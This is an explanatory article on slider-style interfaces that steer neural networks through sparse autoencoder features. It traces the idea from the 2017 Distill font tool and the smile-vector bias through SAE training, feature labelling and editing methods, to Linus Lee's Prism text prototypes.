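# Direct-manipulation interfaces built on sparse autoencoder features, 2024 to 2026

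## What the Distill essays hoped for, and how to judge whether it came about

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns an input into an output. Users rarely change these numbers directly. They usually type an instruction, look at the result, and type another. Since 2024, some researchers and companies have built tools that let users change the activations by moving a slider or dragging a paintbrush, which alters the text or picture the network produces. The controls are based on a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which match a concept a person can recognise.

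The hope behind these tools is older than the technique. Two articles in Distill, an online machine learning journal, set it out in December 2017 and March 2018. Beyond convenience, the articles suggested that working directly with the representations inside a model might let people think in ways they could not before, as algebra and maps had done. Judging whether something like this has happened, or whether the tools are still demonstrations, requires an agreed standard.

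### Acting on things instead of describing them

"Direct manipulation" is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's term for a style of interface. *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* lists three properties of this style. The objects and actions of interest stay visible. The user points, drags or presses a labelled button instead of typing commands in a complex syntax. Each action is quick, small and reversible, and its effect is visible immediately.

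In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) tried to explain why this should feel easier. They contrasted two metaphors for using a computer. In the first, the user talks to an intermediary about a world the user can't see. In the second, the interface is itself a small world in which the user acts. They also described two gaps that take effort to cross. The "gulf of execution" lies between having a goal and finding the command for it, and the "gulf of evaluation" lies between seeing the output and judging whether it meets the goal. A chatbot fits the conversation metaphor almost exactly. Hutchins and colleagues warned, however, that direct manipulation has drawbacks too. Language is good at abstraction, and a user can ask for anything in a sentence but can only adjust what someone has built a slider for.

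Early evidence for sliders over sentences comes from Shneiderman's group, which built search tools for houses and films. Users dragged sliders to set, say, the number of bedrooms or the length of a film, and found what they wanted faster than with natural-language queries. This is weak evidence for interfaces to neural networks, partly because the language systems were those of the early 1990s. The more important reason is that a database of houses has a column for bedrooms, so a bedroom slider is sure to control what its label says. Neural networks have no such columns, so anyone building a slider for "formal" or "dog" must first find something inside the network that behaves like one.

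Augmentation, the larger idea, means extending what a person can do or think rather than handing the task to a machine. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) defined it as raising a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He meant a whole way of working, not "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations".

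### The font tool

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen (2017) proposed combining Engelbart's programme with machine learning. Their main example was a tool for type designers that ran in the reader's web browser. A designer who had sketched a letter could use separate controls to make it bolder, more slanted or narrower.

The interface was built on a generative model, a network that produces new examples of the kind of thing it was trained on. An image of a letter 64 pixels wide and 64 high takes 4,096 numbers to write down, but the model produced the image from 40. These 40 numbers mark a point in the model's latent space, and moving the point changes the font. The model learned this compressed description by training on more than 50,000 fonts from the web. Because the description was general rather than a list of those fonts, the model could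 also draw fonts it had not been trained on.

To make a control for boldness, Carter and Nielsen took the 40 numbers for each of several bold fonts and averaged them, did the same for several non-bold fonts, and subtracted:

*bolding vector = average of the bold fonts − average of the non-bold fonts*

*new font = starting font + (amount × bolding vector)*

The subtraction should cancel whatever the bold fonts share with the others and leave the direction that corresponds to boldness. The user's control sets how much of that direction to add, and a negative amount makes the letter lighter. The model then turns the new 40 numbers back into pixels.

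Carter and Nielsen took the method from *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues, 2015), which had used it to add spectacles or a fringe to photographs of faces. The vector that is added is generally called an "attribute vector". In the font model all the latent vectors have the same length, so Carter and Nielsen used a modified addition that preserves it. White's *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) had described what can go wrong when one moves between two images without preserving length. In a typical latent space of 100 dimensions, nearly every random vector has a length close to 10, but the midpoint of a straight line between two of them has a length of only about 7. The model almost never encounters such points, and the pictures it produces from them are poor.

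The same recipe works for attributes other than boldness. A reader could drag five to ten serif fonts into one box and five to ten sans-serif fonts into another, and the tool would immediately make a serif control. The user defined the control by showing examples and needed no word for it. A sparse autoencoder instead produces thousands of directions first, and somebody has to find out afterwards what each one does.

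Carter and Nielsen cared most about what the bolding control did beyond thickening. A naive program that adds pixels around the edge of a letter soon fills in the triangle at the top of a capital A. The font tool kept the triangle open by moving the crossbar down and thickening the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones. It also kept the height of the letters roughly constant. Professional type designers follow both rules, the first to keep the letter legible. The model learned them from the fonts without anyone programming them. The results were still crude. Edges became ragged and serifs began to vanish when the user increased the boldness a lot, and many of the fonts had a Q without a tail, as Carter and Nielsen noted.

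They found the same pattern in a 2016 drawing tool by Zhu and colleagues, which let a user rough out a shoe or a landscape in a few strokes. The program searched latent space for a point close to the current image that would produce a picture matching the strokes. When the user filled in the sole of a shoe, the model made the whole shoe narrower and sleeker while keeping it looking like a shoe.

### Outsourcing thought, or changing it

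Carter and Nielsen described two ideas of what a computer is for. In the first, a person asks a question, such as where an artillery shell will land or which move to play in a game, and the machine returns the answer. They called this cognitive outsourcing, and thought most work on artificial intelligence belonged to it. In the second, the machine supplies new objects and operations that people take into their own thinking. Someone fluent in the image editor Photoshop can think "apply the clone stamp to that layer", a thought nobody could have had before clone stamps and layers existed. Carter and Nielsen called such operations "interface primitives", and placed them in the same tradition as Descartes's translation of geometry into algebra and the physicist Richard Feynman's diagrams of the interaction of light and matter.

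The Distill essays took the unfashionable view that a really new representation will look strange, so an interface that any novice can use at once probably contains nothing new. They based this on the history of representations such as Feynman's diagrams, which baffled the physicists who first saw them in 1948 and which people only later found more powerful than the conventional algebra. They argued that an interface should put the deep principles of a subject into a form that the user can handle and eventually absorb.

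The argument is attractive, but in 2017 it rested on analogy. Carter and Nielsen reported no study of anyone using the font tool, so it is unknown whether any designer learned anything from it. Their example also shows how the hope could fail. The model contained the rule about keeping the triangle of the A open, but the tool applied the rule without showing it. A user could outsource the work to the tool by dragging the slider, getting a well-made bold A and learning nothing about type. Carter and Nielsen acknowledged this, writing that the principle was "merely implicit in the model" and that a better tool would make it visible.

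*Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) summarises a workshop at which Zindulka and colleagues argued both for and against direct manipulation. It may spare people the work of wording a prompt and free their attention for harder questions. But putting a request into words makes people work out what they want and break the task into parts, and a slider may remove that occasion to think. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on whether the person already knows what they want.

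### The doubts of 2017

Carter and Nielsen listed several worries, the best documented of which concerns the smile vector. White had used the subtraction method to build an online service that added or removed smiles in photographs of faces. Removing a smile also made the face more masculine.

The smile vector includes some gender because the smiling and unsmiling groups had different proportions of men and women. The photographs came from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 pictures of faces with labels for 40 attributes. By White's count, smiling men made up 17% of the pictures, unsmiling men 25%, smiling women 31% and unsmiling women 27%. Men were therefore about 35% of the smiling group and 48% of the unsmiling one. The vector is the difference between the two groups' averages, so it points partly towards "female" when the user adds a smile and partly towards "male" when the user takes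 one away. Larsen and colleagues had already warned that the method would have trouble with attributes that often occur together, such as heavy make-up and lipstick.

White fixed this by duplicating pictures until smiling and gender were balanced, then averaging again, and the gender shift disappeared. The same method separated smiling from having an open mouth, even though three quarters of the smiling faces had open mouths. But it works only if somebody has noticed the entanglement and has labels for it. White also built a vector for removing blur and found that it brightened the pictures, apparently because the people who labelled CelebA had tended to call dark photographs blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so White could not balance it. He instead blurred sharp photographs with software and used those for the subtraction, which is possible for few attributes other than blur.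 Carter and Nielsen concluded more generally that finding such biases takes careful auditing, and that nobody knew how to make sure an audit was complete.

They also worried that a tool that keeps the user among plausible fonts or landscapes might produce only clichés. They distinguished the everyday work of a craftsman, who recombines good existing practice, from the work of a Monet or a Picasso, who broke with it. They thought the tools promising for the first kind of work but had less to offer for the second. A perfectly trained model of the kind behind the shoe tool would only reproduce its training data, and they noted that artists such as Mario Klingemann and Mike Tyka were getting interesting work out of imperfect models. They wondered if a model trained on paintings from before cubism could lead someone to discover cubism, and answered that no model of 2017 could. Tankelevitch and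 colleagues have since listed the homogenising of creative work among the risks of generative AI in general.

Carter and Nielsen also predicted that better methods would replace attribute vectors within a few years. Adding one fixed vector to every font assumes that making a serif font bold is the same operation as making a sans-serif font bold, but type designers go about the two quite differently. Carter and Nielsen expected the interface pattern, a control for some high-level and perhaps user-defined quality, to remain in use after the methods changed.

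Nine years later, the essays look right about the pattern but, so far, wrong about the vectors. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing tool in which a user can name a quality and get a slider for it. The tool makes the slider from a contrast between examples, much as the font tool did. A sparse autoencoder finds its directions differently, but each feature is still one fixed direction, so the objection about serif and sans-serif fonts applies to it too. The side effects also remain. In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) report that vectors for steering language models work unreliably outside the conditions they were derived in, and disturb unrelated behaviour.

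### Human scale

The second Distill article came three months after the first, and Shan Carter co-wrote both. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) wanted to show people what an image classifier detects at each stage as it decides that a photograph contains, say, a Labrador retriever. Their interfaces were mostly for looking at the network rather than changing it, but they had the same problem as every later slider panel, which is that the network had more parts than they could usefully show a user. They could give each part a meaning by drawing the sort of image it responds to, but there were tens of thousands of parts, and pooling them into hundreds of detectors still left too many.

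Olah and colleagues answered that an interface must be "human scale" as well as meaningful, which they achieved by grouping parts that tend to act together. Goodfire, a company that builds tools from model internals, quoted this requirement in its 2025 *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, when it bundled features into larger units for an image editor. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that any grouping discards information. Any label does too. Their classifier had several detectors for floppy ears, which differed in droop, in length and in what surrounded the ear, and those differences are lost when all of them are labeled "floppy ear". Some detectors might not correspond to anything people have a word for.

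This is in tension with the previous year's essay. A panel of twenty sliders with familiar names is human scale, and a novice can use it immediately. But if every slider is labeled with a word the user already knew, it is hard to see how the panel would give them a new primitive of thought. On Carter and Nielsen's theory, the strange directions are the valuable ones, but they are also the hardest to describe in a short label and the first that a designer trimming the panel would drop.

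### Three tests

Three questions follow from all this. The first two are working criteria of this reference; the third is Carter and Nielsen's own.

One test is whether a control has the effect its label names. A control can fail by having no effect, by having a different effect, or by having the named effect along with others, as the smile vector did. Olah and colleagues expected that a key mark of a trustworthy interface would be that it does not lead people to false conclusions about the model, as a mislabeled slider does. Experimenters can do much of this testing without human subjects, by moving the control many thousands of times and measuring what changes.

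One test is whether people work better, or more easily, with the handle than with prompting. Carter and Nielsen did not need this comparison in 2017, when the alternative to the font tool was years of training in type design, or a conventional program that somebody would have had to write. Now a user can type "make it bolder", and Huang and colleagues observe that people interact with AI almost entirely in this way. A slider therefore has to improve on a quick, flexible method that everyone already knows how to use. The best reason to think it might is that recognising a useful change is easier than recalling it and putting it into words, which is the premise of Mallavarapu and Gu's tool. Only studies with people can settle the question, and they need to compare the slider with prompting the same model, because outperforming a worse slider is weak evidence that it is better than prompting.

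Carter and Nielsen named wide use by creators as the long-term test, and asked whether artists would develop remarkable new styles with such tools and scientists reach an understanding not otherwise possible. A tool may be widely used without changing how people work, or may change the work of only a few people. Changes in how people work are harder to establish than use. As Tankelevitch and colleagues point out, qualities such as critical thinking and agency are largely private, and people who report on their own differ in what they take the words to mean. A user's statement that a tool changed their thinking is some evidence, but work they could not have made without the tool is stronger evidence.

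Carter and Nielsen expected a research community to form around these questions within a few years, with its own workshops and standards. One now exists, somewhat later than they expected. The Tools for Thought workshop, which Tankelevitch and colleagues describe, drew 56 participants and more than 70 submissions in Yokohama in April 2025. It covered generative AI in general, and ways to manipulate a model's internals were at most a small part of it. The tools have mostly gone to specialists. Huang and colleagues include eleven interfaces to model internals in their survey and classify three as made for lay users. They write that auditors and safety researchers have benefited most from such interfaces so far.

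## How a sparse autoencoder feature becomes a control

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations, have a language model name the directions the autoencoder finds, and connect a slider to one of them.

### Why neurons make poor handles

Some neurons, the individual numbers in a layer, have one clean meaning. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reported in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, and that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. If one neuron tracked dogs and another tracked formality, a slider could be attached directly to each, without an autoencoder.

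Their explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer of two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, so five features stored there must overlap. If the five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and a measurement along one direction picks up 31% of whatever lies along the next. This leakage, called interference, does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input, because overlapping features are then rarely active at the same time.

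The directions also need not line up with individual neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a single neuron can overlap with several meaningful directions, so a slider attached to it would change several concepts at once.

Most of the direct evidence for superposition comes from very small networks. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Goodfire called superposition largely an intuition, with some support from the success of sparse autoencoders. Some of that support comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of its own model, Claude 3 Sonnet. For 82% of the features they checked, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. They also asked a stronger Claude model to explain 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and it did significantly better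 on the features.

### Training the autoencoder

Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations at one layer. Each token (a word or part of a word) gives a list *x* of *m* numbers. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns this list into *n* feature values, where *n* is much larger than *m*:

*fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)*

Here *fᵢ* is the value of feature *i*, *eᵢ* is a list of *m* weights, and *bᵢ* is a constant. The dot means the encoder multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The "max" turns negative totals into zero, so a feature is either off or positive.

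The cut-off at zero can make features much easier to recover. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe two rare features stored in a single number, one on the positive side and the other on the negative. A formula with the cut-off recovers both almost perfectly, while any purely linear formula leaves at least half of the variation in each unexplained.

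The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from the feature values:

*x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ*

*x̂* is the reconstruction, *c* is a constant list of *m* numbers, and *dᵢ* is the direction for feature *i*, also a list of *m* numbers. A slider will later shift the activations along *dᵢ*.

Training adjusts all the weights, directions and constants to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

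*loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)*

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between *x* and *x̂*. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the researchers choose its weight, the positive number *λ*. A feature therefore stays at zero unless using it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second. In this formula, every direction has length one. Otherwise training could halve a feature's value and double the length of its direction, which would cut the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

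Templeton and colleagues trained three of these autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

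The penalty makes training set feature values too low, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use the features as controls. If a single active feature has true value *a* and the autoencoder gives it the value *f*, the loss is *(a − f)² + λf*, which is smallest at *f = a − λ/2*. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this "shrinkage" in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest feature values on each input.

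The penalty also does not discourage duplicates, because it is the same for two copies of a feature at half strength as for one at full strength. Goodfire often found such "echo" features in its autoencoder for Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Turning a behaviour up normally required adjusting only one copy, but turning it down frequently required setting several to negative values.

A third consequence is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. Shi and colleagues describe a feature in Google's Gemma 2 for words beginning with S. It stayed off at the word "short" because a separate feature for that word already carried the information about its first letter. A user who set the S feature to zero would therefore change nothing at "short".

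### Naming the features

A newly trained feature has a direction and a number. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was number 31,164,353. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers run more text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and ask a language model what the passages have in common. They shorten the answer to a phrase and use it as the feature's label. Goodfire gave Claude examples from the whole range of activation levels, because the strongest examples alone can make a feature look narrower than it is.

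The label then gets a score. In Goodfire's method, a language model uses the label to distinguish a passage that activates the feature from one that doesn't, and the score is the proportion it gets right. A harder version compares the feature with those whose labels are most similar, and the model has to find one true example among three distractors. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activating passages for each of four features, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Passages with the strongest activations fitted the labels very well, but those with weaker activations fitted less closely. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded a little to other San Francisco landmarks. The team had picked these four features for being easy to interpret, so the result does not carry over to a typical feature.

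A label can also score well when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" did well under an early scoring method, which gave most weight to covering the cases where the feature was active and little to excluding cases where it wasn't. People also find patterns easily. In a 2021 experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, people saw a common pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated single coordinates of a language model, and in 82% of the sets for random directions.

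Even a perfect label describes only what turns a feature on, and it can be hard to predict from that what will happen when a user turns the feature up. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on many kinds of bugs in computer code. When they raised it on a correct program, the model made up an error message. When they pushed it far below zero on a program with a misspelled variable, the model printed the output that the correct program would have given. Both effects make sense afterwards, but a user who saw only a slider marked "code error" might have expected that raising it would make the model write buggy code or get better at finding bugs.

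Goodfire found that labelling worked badly for many of the most influential features. These were often active on punctuation or on special tokens that mark the parts of a conversation, so Claude labelled them as punctuation features and missed the information about the context that the model stored there. Goodfire's interface partly worked around this problem by estimating how much a small change in each feature would alter the model's score for the word it had just produced, then showing the user the features with the largest estimated effects.

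### Three ways to make the edit

There are three basic ways to turn a slider's position into new activations, and a toy case shows how they differ. Take a layer with three activations and an autoencoder with two features, "skiing" and "snow". (A real layer has thousands of activations and many more features than that.) The skiing direction is (1, 0, 0) and the snow direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The encoder computes the feature values from the activations *x₁*, *x₂* and *x₃* as follows:

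*skiing = max(0, x₁ − 0.75x₂)*

*snow = max(0, 1.25x₂)*

At the current word the activations are (4, 4, 1). The encoder gives skiing a value of 1 and snow a value of 5, and the decoder turns these back into 1 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4, 4, 0). Neither feature covers the third activation, so the reconstruction misses (0, 0, 1).

**Addition** needs only the direction. With the slider at 3, the tool adds three times the skiing direction to the activations:

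*(4, 4, 1) + 3 × (1, 0, 0) = (7, 4, 1)*

Adding 3 to the skiing feature raises its value here from 1 to 4. The addition applies equally at every word, so a value of 0 at another word would become 3.

**Clamping** gives the feature the same value at every word. With the clamp at 3, a skiing value of 1 goes up to 3, and a value of 5 would come down to 3. The simplest way to carry this out is to run the decoder on the changed values and pass on the result:

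*3 × (1, 0, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (6, 4, 0)*

This has the intended effect on skiing but erases the third activation. The loss is considerable in a real model. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from an autoencoder of 16 million features, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. A tool built this way would make the text worse even if the user moved no sliders.

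**Keeping the error** avoids the damage, and both Anthropic and Goodfire did it. The tool works out what the autoencoder has missed, changes the feature value, decodes, and puts the missing part back:

*(6, 4, 0) + (0, 0, 1) = (6, 4, 1)*

Since the decoder only adds things up, everything except the changed feature cancels out. If *v* is the new value of feature *i*, the whole procedure comes down to this:

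*new x = x + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ*

A clamp that keeps the error is an addition whose size varies from word to word. If *v* equals the value the feature already had, the activations stay the same, so the user can always get back to the unedited output, which is the kind of reversibility Shneiderman asked for.

The model then runs its remaining layers on the new activations. Templeton and colleagues edited the activations at every token, including those the model had just written, so the edit affected every later word.

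### Strength and overlap

Feature values have no natural unit, so the right setting for a slider isn't obvious. Templeton and colleagues measured strength in multiples of the highest value they had seen the feature take in ordinary text. They typically had to exceed that maximum to get interesting results, and they mostly worked between −10 and 10 times the maximum. They suspected this was necessary because they changed one feature at a time, whereas several related features tend to be active together in ordinary text. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token forever. Goodfire was more cautious and stopped its sliders at the observed maximum in either direction. In a later study of features for social bias and political views, Anthropic found a range of strengths that suited all 29 features it tested.

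Strength is also a problem because the directions overlap. In the toy case, the snow value is still 5 after the edit because the encoder's weights correct for the overlap between skiing and snow. The model's later layers have their own weights and may not make this correction. Suppose a neuron in one of these layers measures how far the activations extend in the snow direction. Its value is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6 before the edit and 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.8 after it. The user changed only skiing, but the neuron's measure of snow also rose. If skiing were clamped at 11 instead of 3, the neuron's value would be 11.6, about twice its value before the edit.

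Superposition works as long as interference is small enough for the network to filter out. A slider set to several times a feature's normal maximum can produce more interference than occurred in training, so a setting high enough to make the wanted effect visible tends to produce unwanted ones too. Someone who turns up skiing may not mind a little extra snow, but would mind if the overlapping feature were something like gender, as with the smile vector. Researchers have tried to limit these side effects by choosing the edit more carefully. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting SAE Features* (2024) describes vectors designed to change one feature while disturbing others as little as possible, and a method called feature gradients searches for altered activations that leave the other feature values unchanged.

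### What changed since the attribute vectors, and what it costs

The edit has hardly changed since the font tool in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, but the sparse autoencoder changes where the directions come from. Researchers train it once on unsorted activations and get all the directions together, without choosing examples of any concept. Templeton and colleagues argued that this can turn up concepts nobody would have thought to look for. Their example was a feature for "internal conflict", which they found while studying deception. This is the most promising difference for anyone who hopes that such tools will provide new concepts to think with.

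It is less clear whether feature directions also steer better. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases in which steering with a feature had worked, and for each they built an attribute vector from one or two examples with the concept and similar ones without it. The attribute vector did about as well in two cases and failed in the other five. The comparison strongly favored features, because it included only cases where they had worked and the attribute vectors were built from very few examples. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that attribute vectors might do as well or better with more examples.

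The autoencoder doesn't fully avoid the smile vector's problem, even though it doesn't require anyone to sort faces into groups. Shi and colleagues report that an autoencoder with too few features tends to merge concepts that often occur together, so a smile feature could still partly encode gender.

Training a sparse autoencoder can take a lot of data and computing power. Gao and colleagues used activations from 40 billion tokens for their GPT-4 autoencoder, and Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more computing power than training the model had. Goodfire found that training on a varied mixture of text gave many features that were easy to interpret, but they seemed less suitable for steering than features from a collection of chatbot conversations. Developers can sometimes avoid this work because Google has released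 more than 400 autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, but each fits only one place in one model.

Labelling the features adds to the cost. Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder had roughly 12 million live features, so labelling them takes at least 12 million requests to a language model, before any scoring. The user then has to find the right feature. Templeton and colleagues could usually do this with one or a few well-chosen prompts, but they were specialists with their own search tools.

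All of these edits also require access to the activations while the model is running. Anyone with suitable hardware can get this access for an open model such as Llama 3. Outsiders can reach a model like Claude only through its developer's service, so only the developer can offer the slider.

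## Linus Lee's prototypes for reading and editing text by concept

Linus Lee, then a research engineer at Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, avoided the problem of access by working with his own model. Between December 2023 and February 2024 he built Prism, a prototype that breaks a sentence into labelled concepts and rewrites it when the user strengthens one of them. He published it in June 2024 with a web demo.

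Since 2022 Lee had been trying to design tools that would let a writer drag a sentence across a model's latent space. In his newsletter *Intelligence salad with a side of generalization* (2024), he listed the 2017 Distill essay among the five or so pieces of research that had most influenced his work. His early prototypes could group similar texts or blend two of them, but he got stuck because he couldn't say what it meant for one text to have a value of 0.8 where another had 0.3. The sparse autoencoder gave him a way to describe in words what such numbers meant.

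### Features of whole sentences

Prism takes apart an embedding, a single list of numbers that a model computes for a whole passage, whereas the autoencoders for Claude and Llama take apart the activations at each token. Passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Lee preferred embeddings because people think in sentences and paragraphs, and he wanted a tool that worked at the same level. His embedding model, Contra, can also generate a passage from an embedding, so Prism edits a passage by computing its embedding, changing the numbers, and having Contra turn them back into text.

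To train the autoencoders, Lee split a general collection of text into about 31 million English sentences and computed an embedding for each. He noted that other published autoencoders had trained on tens of billions of samples. The dictionary he recommended has about 8,000 features for embeddings of 1,024 numbers, or roughly eight features per number. He tried ratios of 16, 32 and 64 without good results, and thought they needed settings he didn't have time to look for.

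GPT-4 labelled each feature after reading up to 50 of the sentences that activated it most. Lee asked GPT-4 what share of the activating and non-activating sentences fit the label, and subtracted the second share from the first to get a confidence score. A label that fits 90% of the first group and 10% of the second scores 0.8. GPT-4 tended to write labels like "Coherent, factual English sentences", which fit nearly everything in both groups and score close to zero. Lee found that the scores agreed with his own judgement of the labels, and he used them to compare training runs without reviewing thousands of features himself.

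Some of the resulting features represent topics, such as railways or baking. Others represent form, such as sentences that begin with "Despite", lists of adjectives separated by commas, or mentions of the numbers 12 or 13. In the demo, a user can paste in text and see which features are most active in it, or pick a feature and see the text rewritten with that feature at several strengths. Lee built the demo for his own research and warned that it wasn't very intuitive.

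### A nautical edit, done three ways

Lee's test passage was a two-sentence description of his own work. In it, he says he investigates the future of knowledge representation and creative work "aided by machine understanding of language", and prototypes software interfaces that make people "clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers". He used three different methods to increase the strength of Prism's "Nautical terms and situations" feature in the passage.

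**Addition** pushes the embedding along the feature's direction. The new passage was about "shipboard knowledge" and about sailors and engineers who make "more fragile and colorful vessels". It kept the research and the creative work but lost the software and the thinkers. The only trace of the dreamers was that the sailors now navigated "more dreamily". Lee said that the theme came through strongly but much of the phrasing was lost.

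Lee calls the clamp that keeps the reconstruction error **SAE intervention**. The text edited this way kept more of the original, including "the representation of human knowledge" and the software. The people the software helps became crews who were turning into "more brilliant navigators".

Lee expected this second method to make cleaner edits because the autoencoder has learned to undo some of the interference between features. But algebraically, a clamp that keeps the error just adds *(v − fᵢ)dᵢ*, so it moves the embedding along the same direction as plain addition. If the original passage had no nautical content, clamping the feature at 2 and adding 2 of it give the same embedding. The two passages must therefore differ because Lee used different strengths or because of some detail of the software, such as randomness in how Contra picks words.

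**Feature gradients**, the third method, is Lee's own invention and does something different. It starts from the question of what a perfect edit would look like to the autoencoder. If Prism encoded the edited embedding, the nautical feature should have the value the user asked for and each of the other 8,000 or so features should have the value it had before. Addition usually misses this target because the directions overlap. So the method searches for an embedding that comes closer:

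1. Encode the original embedding and record all its feature values.
2. Copy the list and change the nautical value to the one the user wants. This is the target, *t*.
3. Make the edit by addition, and call the result *z*.
4. Encode *z* and measure how far its feature values are from the target.
5. Shift *z* slightly in the direction that shrinks this distance fastest, and go back to step 4.
6. After 500 rounds, with the shifts getting smaller towards the end, turn *z* into text.

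The distance in step 4 is the mean squared error, where *Eⱼ(z)* is the value the encoder gives feature *j*:

*distance = [(E₁(z) − t₁)² + (E₂(z) − t₂)² + … + (Eₙ(z) − tₙ)²] / n*

Suppose there were only three features, "nautical", "research" and "travel", with target values of 2, 0.8 and 0. After the addition, the encoder might give 1.9, 0.5 and 0.4, because the nautical direction overlaps with the other two. The distance is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.16) / 3, or about 0.087, and most of it comes from the unwanted "travel" value. The search adjusts the embedding to lower "travel" and raise "research" while keeping "nautical" near its target. This is the same procedure that trains a neural network, except that the network stays fixed and the embedding changes.

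The passage Lee got this way ends with a woman who trains her crew to "become better thinkers and more prolific swimmers". It keeps the frame of the original second sentence almost intact, and Lee judged that it preserved much of the wording and structure. It is less clear that it preserved more of the meaning, since it drops both the software, which the second method had kept, and the representation of knowledge.

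Lee didn't match the three methods for how nautical they made the passage, and a weaker edit will always leave more of the original wording. His published code also appears to measure the distance to the original feature values, including the unchanged nautical value, instead of to the target. Unless another part of the program supplies the edited values under the same name, the search starts from the result of the addition and moves back towards the unedited passage, so its apparent precision may partly come from making a weaker edit.

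All three versions dropped the topic of machine understanding of language and changed Lee's "I" to "she" or "her". The nautical feature may not have caused the pronoun change, since a woman also appeared when Lee turned up a feature for randomness. Contra's conversion from numbers back to words is imperfect, so some apparent side effects of the edit may be conversion errors. Running the passage through Contra several times without an edit would distinguish the two.

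Lee's rule of thumb, after hundreds of edits, was that addition works best for broad qualities such as topic, voice or style, and feature gradients work best for narrow ones such as mentioning a particular word or number. He guessed that broad edits benefit from the overlap between features, because a passage about the sea should also have more weather and travel in it. If he is right, which is plausible, interference sometimes improves an edit.

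Lee also tried several edits at once. When he turned up historical analysis, baking and seafaring together, the passage became one about shipwrecks, cake decorations and the craft of "sailing and vanilla". He counted this as evidence that edits combine predictably. All three themes do appear, but little of the original passage remains, and a writer using these edits would presumably want to keep more of it.

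### What the maker's own judgement is worth

Lee wrote that the method could not yet compete with prompting a larger model for general editing. He also said that he had picked the features and edits by hand and that readers should not take them as typical. He calls Prism an "experimental prototype" with "early signs of life" on his *Research* page.

One of Lee's edits turned the passage into broken but recognisable French, although Contra had learned from text filtered to be mostly English. The result surprised Lee, and it shows that a direction in the embedding space can encode a language. But a hand-picked example doesn't show how often a user who picks one of the 8,000 features at random will get the effect its label describes. Lee chose the feature, strength, method and passage, and he knew which combinations had worked before, which a new user of the demo would not.

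Lee's conclusion that prompting worked better than Prism deserves more weight than his positive verdicts. He had spent months on the tool and had reason to prefer it, so he was probably being fair to it. But he was comparing Prism, which used a small model, with prompting the larger models of 2024, which were far weaker than today's. The comparison doesn't show how well the same controls would work on a large model.

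### Designs for a text synthesizer

Lee was at least as interested in reading text as in editing it. In a note, *Updates on 2024/6/18* (2024), he wrote that most people wanted to use interpretability to interact with models, but he thought the bigger idea was to interact with information, using the model only as a lens. Five days later he published *Synthesizer for thought* (2024), an essay that is mainly a collection of interface designs.

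The essay begins with the history of the synthesizer. For most of history, people made sounds by rubbing strings or blowing through tubes. Then physicists worked out that any sound is a combination of waves, and engineers built devices to split sounds into waves and make new sounds from waves alone. This led to the synthesizer and new genres of music. Lee proposed that Prism's two operations, splitting a text into features and using them to steer it, might do the same for writing.

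The only one of the essay's designs for text that existed as working software was the simplest, a heatmap. It colours the parts of a text where a chosen feature is active. Lee's screenshot shows the opening of *Moby-Dick* with a feature for water and the natural environment selected, and the highlighting falls on the sentences about sailing, the ocean and the Manhattan waterfront. He imagined a researcher using the heatmap across thousands of books, with features such as "escalating rhetoric", and zooming in where the colour was densest. A search engine, by contrast, would give the researcher a ranked list of a few dozen items.

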